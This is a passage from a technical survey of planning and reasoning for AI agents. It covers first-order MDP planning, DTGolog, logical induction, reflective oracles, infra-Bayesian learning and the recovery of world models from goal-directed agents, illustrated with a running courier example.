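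Many of the new cases contradict themselves, such as "no box is in Paris, and b is in Paris". No algorithm can recognise every contradiction in first-order logic. An undetected contradiction leaves a useless case that the next backup combines with all the others, although the values remain correct. Sanner and Boutilier therefore run a theorem prover with a time limit and store the cases in diagrams that share their common parts.

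Their program solved the problem in the table in 15.7 seconds on a 2 GHz computer. It took 70.4 seconds when the probabilities also depended on rain, and 489 seconds when there were also two types of box with different rewards. ReBel, a program for a less expressive language, solved the version with rain in under six seconds on a somewhat faster computer. So part of the running time comes from allowing formulas that this problem doesn't need.

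A small change to the reward can also make the number of cases infinite. If the agent receives the reward only when every box is at its destination, the value depends on how many boxes are still undelivered. A table that covers any number of boxes therefore needs separate rows for one undelivered box, two undelivered boxes and so on. The same problem arises if trucks can use only certain roads and the description doesn't include the map, because the value then depends on the possible routes.

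Sanner and Boutilier report that their exact method didn't scale to problems from the 2004 and 2006 planning competitions, which typically had more complex rewards of this kind. For these problems they split the reward into parts, approximate the value by a weighted sum of a few fixed functions, and choose the weights by linear programming. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

### Programs with open choices

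The designer of an agent often knows roughly what a good policy looks like. Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus, lets the designer write this knowledge as a program. The program can contain loops and conditions, but also open choices, such as "do A or B" or "pick a person and do A for that person". In the original version of Golog, any choices are acceptable if they allow the program to finish.

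*Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) extended Golog with nature's choices and rewards. The result, DTGolog, makes each open choice to maximise expected reward by searching a tree of the possible futures that the program permits. At an open choice, it calculates the value of each option and keeps the best one. At a random action, it averages over nature's choices and adds a sensing step to the policy so that the agent can tell which result occurred.

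If the program leaves no choices open, DTGolog just runs it. If the program allows any action at any time, DTGolog has to solve the whole MDP. Because situations record the whole history, a reward can depend on when something happened. In one example, delivering someone's mail is worth 30 points at first and 0.1 points less for each unit of time that passes.

The researchers tested DTGolog on a robot that delivered mail in their office building. The program was a loop in which the robot picked a person with undelivered mail whom it hadn't yet tried, then went to deliver that person's mail. The steps of a delivery were fixed, so the robot only had to choose the order of deliveries, taking into account how likely each person was to be in. When a high-priority recipient became unlikely enough to be in his office, the robot served a lower-priority colleague first, without any change to the program.

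Without the program, DTGolog could search only seven steps ahead in about a minute, barely enough to serve one person. With the program, planning took about one second for three people, nine seconds for four and six minutes for five, and the policies completed the program with probabilities 0.94, 0.93 and 0.88 respectively. The full MDP for five people and seven locations has more than 2.7 billion states.

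These times show how much the program helps a tree search, but not how DTGolog compares with other ways of solving large MDPs. They also rise steeply because the program doesn't fix the order, and the number of possible orders grows from 6 to 24 to 120.

A program can also exclude the best policy. The mail robot's program makes it finish one delivery before starting the next, so it never considers carrying mail to two neighbouring offices on one trip. This makes no difference if the robot can carry only one item at a time. Otherwise, the designer accepts a policy that may be worse to make the search much smaller. Like a shield, the program restricts what the agent can do, but it does so to save computation rather than to prevent harm.

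*A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains* (Rens, 2010) extends DTGolog to agents that can't fully observe the state, and uses the result as the planner of a BDI agent.

### Leaving uncertainty to probability

First-order logic can express uncertainty through disjunction, the word "or". For example, a description can state that after taking the stairs the courier is in the office or broken. Poole calls disjunction "a rather blunt instrument". It doesn't specify how likely each result is. Adding probabilities to first-order logic while keeping disjunction would put two kinds of uncertainty in the same description. Poole's independent choice logic removes disjunctive uncertainty altogether.

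A description in this logic has two parts. The first is a collection of alternatives, each of which is a set of options and belongs to an agent. Nature counts as an agent, and its alternatives have probabilities. The second part is a set of rules that give the consequences of the choices. For the courier, the alternatives and rules could be:

- At each step, the courier chooses between the stairs and the lift.
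- At each step, nature chooses whether the lift would work, with probability 0.5 each way.
- Nature chooses whether the stairs would hold, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.
- If the courier is in the hall, chooses the lift and the lift works, the courier is in the office at the next step. Similar rules cover the other results.

Once every agent has made its choices, the rules determine whether each statement is true or false. The probability of a statement is the total probability of nature's choices that make it true. If one power cut could both stop the lift and darken the stairs, the modeller would add the power cut as another alternative and make the rules for the lift and the stairs depend on it.

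In *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus and Conditional Plans*, Poole attributes many of the difficulties in representing actions to how first-order logic handles uncertainty. Simple solutions to the frame problem, like Reiter's, work when actions are deterministic and the agent knows all the facts. If nature's choices contain all the uncertainty, the rules themselves describe a deterministic, fully known world, so these solutions apply.

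The logic can also describe several agents with different aims, which an ordinary MDP can't. In one of Poole's examples, a footballer takes a penalty while the goalkeeper jumps left or right. Each does better by being unpredictable. Given the scoring probabilities in the example, the kicker should kick right with probability 8/15.

A modeller who doesn't know how likely each result of taking the stairs is may object that listing the possible results is at least honest. Poole answers that some languages are meant to let people state whatever they know, while others, including his own, guide the modeller by prescribing which information is needed. This makes sense for an agent that has to weigh the stairs against the lift. But the modeller still doesn't know the probabilities, and people who reject a single set of probabilities in Ellsberg's urn example would reject one here too. The new notation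 doesn't make planning easy either, because finding an optimal plan is undecidable in general when the language has variables for objects.

### From narratives to decisions

The probabilistic event calculus is a logical language for describing how a story unfolds over time. A description gives the possible starting states, the effects of actions, and the times at which an agent may act. For example, it might state that if the courier is in the hall, it calls the lift at noon with probability 0.8. A program can use the description to calculate how likely a fact is to hold at a later time. The language has no rewards, so it can be used to predict what an agent will do but not to work out what the agent should do.

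*A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, D'Asaro and Dickens, 2025) makes it possible to apply MDP methods to problems written in the event calculus. In the event calculus, time passes whether or not anyone acts, and several actions can happen at once, but the agent in a standard MDP takes exactly one action at every step. The event calculus also describes the world by its properties, while the states of a standard MDP have no internal structure.

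The translation numbers the states and replaces single actions with "action-taking situations", which are sets of actions taken at the same time. The empty set means that nobody acts. Suppose the courier calls the lift with probability 0.8 and, independently, radios ahead with probability 0.5. The courier does both with probability 0.4, only calls the lift with probability 0.4, only radios with probability 0.1 and does neither with probability 0.1. The policy gives these probabilities for each state and time, because actions in the event calculus can depend on the time.

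Prediction then requires only repeated multiplication by a transition matrix. The original program listed every possible course of events, and their number grows exponentially. However, faster methods already existed, and Xu and colleagues leave a formal analysis of efficiency to later work. The translation is also less compact than a description by facts, because it creates a state for every combination of the facts' values.

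More importantly, the agent can now pursue a goal. The modeller adds rewards, for example for reaching a goal or for avoiding undesirable actions, and a standard learning algorithm finds a policy. Xu and colleagues also suggest a constant penalty per step to encourage speed. This can change the courier's optimal policy, although they state that it doesn't change the fundamental optimal policy. Without discounting, the lift's expected return is 1 minus twice the penalty, because it takes two steps on average, and the stairs' is 0.9 minus the penalty for one step. If the penalty is more than 0.1, the stairs become the better choice.

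A program can translate the learned policy back into readable rules of the form "do this at this time if these facts hold", leaving out states that the agent can't reach and facts that don't affect the action. The policy has to be deterministic, because the event calculus gives each action its own independent probability. If a policy chose the lift or the stairs with equal probability, a courier following the rules would attempt both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the whole process on a small delivery problem with boxes, where the learner found an optimal policy.

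### First-order planning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made progress on rewards that depend on how many objects meet a certain condition. *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mayor who can ban any group of citizens from travelling during an epidemic. The mayor gains a point for each healthy citizen, loses one for each sick citizen and gains two for each who travels. With 100 citizens there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, but if the citizens are indistinguishable, only the size of the group matters, which leaves 101 possibilities.

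Their planner, Foreplan, keeps such counts instead of tracking individuals. It finds exact solutions in time polynomial in the number of objects, and was at least 10,000 times faster than the methods it was compared with. Its running time is still exponential in two measures of how closely the relations are connected, but Marwitz and colleagues say these are usually small. An approximate version removes the exponential dependence on one of them, and its error is bounded.

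Foreplan takes the number of objects as an input, so its solution, unlike the table for the boxes, doesn't cover every number at once. But it can handle rewards that would give symbolic dynamic programming infinitely many cases. This advantage shrinks as the objects become more varied. For example, counting boxes would not be enough if each had a different destination.

Other planners use regression without applying it to the whole value function. An earlier paper, *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, uses regression to generate formulas. A learner then uses these formulas and the solutions to small problems to build a policy for relational MDPs. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) solves small training problems one goal at a time, regresses each goal through the plan that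 achieved it, and replaces the particular objects with variables.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bring a cake into the kitchen, where there is also a dog. Regressing the goal through the last action, putting the cake down, gives "the robot is in the kitchen and holding the cake". The dog is left out because it is irrelevant to the goal. The resulting rule is that a robot holding an object at the place where it belongs should put it down. The planner, called MOOSE, clearly outperformed leading planners on problems that are easy to solve but hard to solve optimally. But it assumes that actions always work, so its rules don't reflect risks like those of the courier's stairs.

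Researchers also still use the situation calculus as a foundation. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses it, together with a successor of Golog, to define what counts as a simplified version of a planning problem. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) studies how large a description becomes when an agent updates it after each action. It notes a lack of implementations and benchmarks that use the calculus's full expressive power, even where reasoning is decidable.

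## Assigning probabilities to logical statements

A complete description of an MDP determines the value of every action, but an agent may not have time to calculate those values. Suppose the courier has the source code of the lift's controller, which runs a long calculation each morning and switches the lift on only if the result is even. The calculation is deterministic, and the courier has all the information needed to work out the result. But it has to set off before it could finish the calculation, so it needs to assign a probability to the result being even.

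Standard probability theory can't represent an agent's uncertainty about logical statements. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the result of a calculation is even, "the result is even" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain that the result is even. Likewise, every theorem must have probability 1, including those that nobody has proved yet. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

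*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the courier's situation logical uncertainty and contrasts it with empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed, which thinking can't remove. Proof-based agents don't solve the problem, because they act only on what they have already proved. According to *Embedded Agency*, logic has the best tools for reasoning about oneself and probability has the best tools for making decisions, so a theory of logical uncertainty has to combine them.

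### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Their theory has three parts:

- A theorem prover adds sentences to a list of proved statements day by day.
- A market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day.
- Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders to buy and sell.

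A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. If shares in "the result is even" and "the result is not even" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and is certain to receive $1.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it would result from some assignment of "true" and "false" that the statements proved so far don't contradict. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is polynomial in n. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

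Traditional arguments for probability theory also rely on bets that a rational agent should never accept. In these arguments, the bookmaker can use any logical fact, so only an agent that knew every theorem would be safe. The new criterion requires the agent to be safe only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On day n it does the following:

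1. Take the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, limit their losses, and give less weight to those further down the list.
2. Combine their orders into those of a single large trader.
3. Search for prices at which this large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

The large trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

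The prices in step 3 exist only because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and suddenly switch to selling once it reached 50 cents, no price would be stable.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose the controller's result is even every day, but the calculation for day n takes 2ⁿ steps. A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to an even result long before the theorem prover can confirm it. More generally, if a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

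Otherwise, a trader could exploit the market. Suppose the price kept falling below 90 cents. The trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than one share.

If the results have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, and half of them are even, the price approaches one half. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the 2ⁿ-th digit is a 7" on day n approaches 0.1. But an efficient trader has time to calculate the n-th digit by day n, so the market has to price statements about that digit almost correctly, which is a very high standard for a reasoner that is supposed to have limited time.

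Logical inductors also learn to trust their own later beliefs. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving, for statements in general, that whatever it proves is true. In Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the authors replace "proves" with "assigns a high probability to" and aim for a property like this:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid \Pr\nolimits_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

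If a reasoner learns that it will later give a logical statement φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p.

This can't hold exactly for every sentence. Let φ be "my later probability for φ is below p". A reasoner that learns that its later probability for φ is above p knows that φ is false. The theorem avoids this case by replacing the sharp test of whether the later probability exceeds p with one whose value rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a small interval. The market can still price sentences of this kind. If φ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, that price approaches p as n grows.

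### What logical induction leaves out

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's probability stays above that level. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a probability that is too low after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability, so the program can't exist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

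A logical inductor also doesn't decide what to think about, so the courier can't direct it to concentrate on today's calculation. The algorithm eventually considers every efficiently computable trader, which makes it far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it only as a theoretical ideal.

The inductor also lacks a rule for action. Choosing the action with the highest conditional expected utility can fail because a conditional probability is a ratio of two prices, and both can approach 0. In the five-and-ten problem, this happens to the prices of "the agent takes action 2" and "the agent takes action 2 and receives 10" if the agent always takes action 1. The theorems make both prices accurate but guarantee nothing about their ratio. Scott Garrabrant has shown that the order in which the algorithm lists its traders can lead such an agent to take the 5.

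Mathematicians face a similar difficulty. In 1993 they could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the theorem was proved in 1994, they could derive any statement from the assumption that it is false, and a logical inductor is not guaranteed to keep giving sensible answers.

### Judging advice by its rewards

Abram Demski tried judging each strategy by its average performance on a sequence of similar problems. Someone has to choose that sequence, and by choosing it they in effect tell the agent how to interpret its situation.

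Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace bets on sentences with advice about actions. Their agent faces one decision after another, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

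- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

An agent that meets these conditions can't get stuck taking the worse action in a repeated five-and-ten problem. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. The hypothesis "take action 2 and expect 1" is correct every time it is tested, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be 1. Its rewards have to match its estimates on average, so it must take action 2 almost every time.

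The theory also covers bets on the results of calculations. Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount x. If no efficient hypothesis can predict the digits better than chance, the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below one half and to take x when it is above.

In another example, option A gives a reward of 1/2, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options and took the better one would contradict itself, because B would be better if it chose A, and A would be better if it chose B. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose A and expect a reward of 1/2.

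These agents consider only the immediate reward, so they don't solve the planning problem of an MDP. They may also choose badly at first, and the theory doesn't give odds for a single bet. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when these agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can settle on cooperation, but they can also settle on many other outcomes.

### Agents that predict each other

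In a game, the program whose output an agent needs to predict may be trying to predict the agent. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly and respond optimally, because the one that predicted a loss would switch its choice. If each program simulated the other, neither would finish. A halting oracle doesn't help, since it can't predict machines that use the same oracle.

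Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random. One can ask it whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if M itself consults the oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, with any odds.

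Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such queries consistently, as long as the machines halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1.

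An agent can use this oracle to maximise expected utility. If it has two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1, one defines a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(1)] - \mathbb{E}[u(0)] + 1}{2}$$

The probability of E is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can choose by checking whether E is more likely than not. For the courier at γ = 0.8, the stairs have a value of 0.9 and the lift about 0.83. With the stairs as action 1, the probability is about 0.53, so the courier takes the stairs.

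E produces its output by simulating the environment, which may contain other agents that use the same method. Each of these agents queries the oracle only once, so the simulation always ends. The agent therefore doesn't need a special theory of other agents, because it treats them as part of the environment.

In Matching Pennies, each player must then choose heads with probability one half. If the first player favoured heads, the oracle's answers would lead the second player to choose tails, and the first player would then have a reason to switch. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each equilibrium also corresponds to some oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play, so the theory doesn't explain how they would agree on one.

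Reflective oracles also don't solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. Agents that use them follow causal decision theory, so two copies of the same agent still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and the modeller has to specify what each action would cause.

Later work weakens the assumption that players know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies in which every player gives the others' actual strategies a probability above 0. Some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the game at first. They are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't compute when the approximation is close enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a similar oracle exists for agents that predict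 a whole universe containing agents like themselves.

### Do capable agents need logic?

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on the theory of agents, debated in 2019 whether such a theory needs logic at all.

Demski argued that reasoning about logical cases helps an agent in the same way as predicting what it will observe. An agent ultimately wants reward and could in principle learn from reward alone, but prediction also teaches it a great deal by giving it feedback before it has to act. Similarly, by testing its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, an agent learns to judge programs that it can't. If it recognises which of these cases resemble its own situation, it has had plenty of practice before its first real try. For example, a chess player who knows the rules is limited by time to think, and can improve without playing a real game.

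Kosoy thought that researchers should first say what an agent ought to achieve, because they can only speculate about how it works inside. Kosoy's usual standard is a regret bound, a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. If learning theory shows that no agent can achieve something, logic can't help an agent achieve it. Kosoy accepted that prediction is useful, since algorithms with regret bounds often rely on predictive models, but knew of no comparable result for logic. Kosoy added that even a chess player needs experience to learn the rules. Demski replied that this experience may be enough to learn the rules but not to learn to play well.

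Kosoy instead proposed connecting a reinforcement learner to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose the courier learns from a few trips that the lift follows a certain short program, but running that program takes all day. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. The courier would need a huge number of trips to discover the longer program from observation alone, but in its free time it can run both programs on many inputs and learn that their outputs match. It then benefits from reasoning it did in advance, without proving any theorems. Kosoy had not yet worked out the details or proved a bound for such a learner.

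In this proposal, Kosoy conceded much of Demski's point that agents can learn from computations as well as from the world. The two still disagreed about statements that no finite computation can settle, such as "this program never stops". Demski saw no natural cutoff that would exclude them without losing something useful. Kosoy answered that an agent will never run a program for more than a limited time anyway.

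Demski argues by analogy with prediction, so Kosoy's request for a theorem is reasonable. But whether a theorem could show an advantage from practice in thought depends on what the regret bound counts. If it counts only steps in the world, and the agent can think for as long as it likes between them, no advantage can appear. Demski therefore wanted a new notion of regret, and Kosoy agreed that the notion needs refining.

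The theory that Demski later developed with Oesterheld and Conitzer partly matches Kosoy's position. It evaluates agents by their rewards and doesn't require them to use formal logic, but its guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy credited logical induction with encouraging a move towards incomplete models, but did not think logic was the important part. The resulting theory, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world, such as "the lift works at least half the time". Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case in that set, as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. An ordinary Bayesian learner has guarantees only if one of its hypotheses describes the environment fully and correctly, which is implausible when the environment is larger than the agent.

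A well-known difficulty with worst-case rules is that new information can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent wins $1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and can win $1 by correctly guessing red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to guess red guarantees only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. But once the agent hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

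*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains how infra-Bayesian agents avoid this. They keep a record of what they would have won in the cases that the observation has ruled out. Let y be the probability of yellow. After hearing "not yellow", the agent scores the two guesses as follows:

- Black: (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3
- Red: 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 in the worst case

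The added y is the value of the yellow case, and including it makes the agent stick to its plan. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. A drawback is that the agent's updated beliefs depend on its rewards and on what it would have done in situations that didn't occur.

The paper also tests a small implementation. When some of the odds were unknown, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. In Newcomb's problem, it took one box. These problems have no changing state, so the tests don't show whether the method would work in a full MDP.

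The meaning of a sentence can also be a set of probability distributions, an idea that Kosoy and others have developed into infra-Bayesian logic. "The lift works at least half the time" stands for the set of distributions that fit it, and joining it to "the stairs rarely injure anyone" with "and" gives the intersection of the two sets. Logic then describes what the agent knows about its environment, and the agent doesn't have to prove theorems about its own program.

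Other work in this line looks for the regret bounds that Kosoy asked for. In one class of models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each state has a recommended action. The model guarantees only that the reward for this action, plus a score for the next state, is at least a certain amount on average. For the courier, a model might guarantee that taking the lift is worth at least 0.9 in this sense, without specifying how often the lift works. This is like one side of the Bellman equation without the transition probabilities. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines whether learners of this kind can also be fast when the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, also in this line of work, appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

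## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent that pursues logical goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers a model of the environment from an agent's policy, the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal. The agent's goals are temporal formulas, which contain no probabilities. If the agent reliably achieves enough of these goals, its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability of each transition in its environment.

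### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The courier's original building fails this last condition, because a broken courier stays broken. Suppose instead that the building has only a hall and an office upstairs. The lift takes the courier from the hall to the office with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in the hall, and the courier can always walk back down.

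A simple goal names some states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. A composite goal lets the agent choose between several lists, and its depth is the length of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The order is strict, so if the list is "eventually take the lift from the hall, and be in the office at the next step", the courier's first ride must succeed.

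The agent is a deterministic policy that receives the goal along with the history. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

To find out how often the lift works, one offers the courier a goal with two halves:

- do action a first, then take the lift from the hall 20 times and arrive at most k times;
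- do action b first, then take the lift from the hall 20 times and arrive more than k times.

Here a and b are any two different actions. Their only purpose is to show which half the courier has chosen. Since it can always return to the hall, its best probability of success in each half comes from the binomial distribution for 20 rides:

| k | At most k arrivals | More than k arrivals | Best first action |
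|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | b |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | b |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | a |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | a |

An optimal courier switches from b to a at k = 14, so the estimate is 14/20 = 0.7. The switch happens at the median number of arrivals, which differs from the average by at most one, so with an optimal agent the estimate is off by at most 1/20. The paper's pseudocode subtracts a half from k before dividing, which gives 0.675. A binary search finds the switch in about five questions. The courier never has to take a ride, because only its first action matters. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

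### How depth and failure rate affect the error

Each ride adds two steps to the list and the opening action adds one, so 20 rides need a depth of 41. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Rides | Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
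|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 401 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 4,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. A courier with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely half when their probabilities are fairly close. With 20 rides, it could switch only at 13, 14 or 15.

Even an agent with δ = 0.9 reveals the probabilities as precisely as one likes if it keeps that failure rate at great depth, because a small mistake about a probability can greatly reduce its chance of achieving a deep goal. Suppose the courier believes that the lift works 72% of the time. With 20 rides it still switches at 14, so the mistake has no effect. With 1,000 rides it switches at 720 instead of 700. At k = 719 it therefore bets on more than 719 arrivals, which has a probability of about 0.09, while 719 or fewer has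 a probability of about 0.91.

Rare transitions are much harder to detect. If the lift worked once in a million rides, an optimal courier would choose "no arrivals" over "at least one" for any number of rides up to about 693,000. Up to that number, the estimate is 0. The absolute error is tiny, but the office is unreachable in the recovered model.

### What the experiments measured

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The maximum depth of the goals ranged from 10 to 600.

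The average error in the recovered probabilities ranged from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and the shallowest goals, to 0.031. Deeper goals reduced the error most for experienced agents. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031 after 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 after 500 steps. An agent with 500 steps has tried each action in each state about five times, so its own beliefs are inaccurate, and deeper goals only reveal those beliefs more precisely.

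All the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. But these agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the choices of an agent that already has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

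Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why a low average failure rate is enough. In one version of the theorem, the average error is at most about 1.7/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N, where δ̄ is the failure rate averaged over all the test goals and N is the number of tries. The result also covers agents that choose at random, for which the estimate comes from adding up the probabilities of choosing b at each k instead of looking for a single switch.

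### Simpler questions

The goal with 20 rides, written out in full, is a choice between more than a million lists, one for each order of successes and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that choices between two lists are enough. Asking the courier whether it would rather try for r arrivals in a row or s failures in a row amounts to comparing Pʳ with (1 − P)ˢ.

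An optimal courier with P = 0.7 prefers three arrivals in a row (probability 0.343) to one failure (probability 0.3), which implies that P is at least 0.682. It prefers one failure to four arrivals in a row (probability 0.240), which implies that P is at most 0.725. These two questions have depth at most 9, but they locate P more precisely than the general bound does at depth 41. The error shrinks like (log n)/n as the depth n grows.

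### Agents that are competent only in places

Requiring the same limit δ on the failure rate for every goal is very strong. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a memoryless policy that is not optimal will exceed the limit on some deep enough goal. The courier that believed the figure was 72% shows how a small, fixed error can have this effect. The proof of Richens and colleagues needs far less than their theorem assumes, because for each transition it uses only about as many goals as there are values of k. But even these goals eventually expose any fixed error.

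Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They ask whether the agent would rather aim for exactly r successes in N tries or exactly r + 1. The larger number is more likely whenever P is above (r + 1)/(N + 1). With 20 rides, an optimal courier prefers 14 arrivals to both 13 and 15, so P lies between 14/21 and 15/21. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

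In experiments with a 20-state environment, this bound came to 0.67% at N = 100, while the bound of Richens and colleagues was 5.31%. This bound is better only for small δ, because its second term doesn't shrink as N grows. With δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, that term alone is 0.083.

The certificate checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, so it requires that probability or a good estimate of it from a simulator or from records. It can therefore audit an agent in a known environment but can't discover unknown probabilities. Lu and colleagues also show that an outside check is necessary, because for an agent that performs badly, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, a courier that switches at k = 6 may be an expert in a building where the lift works 30% of the time, or it may be wrong about a lift that works 70%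 of the time.

In a maze with 625 cells, the agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that does well on tasks involving only certain actions encodes an accurate model of those actions, which may cover only a small part of the environment.

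### Agents that cannot see the state

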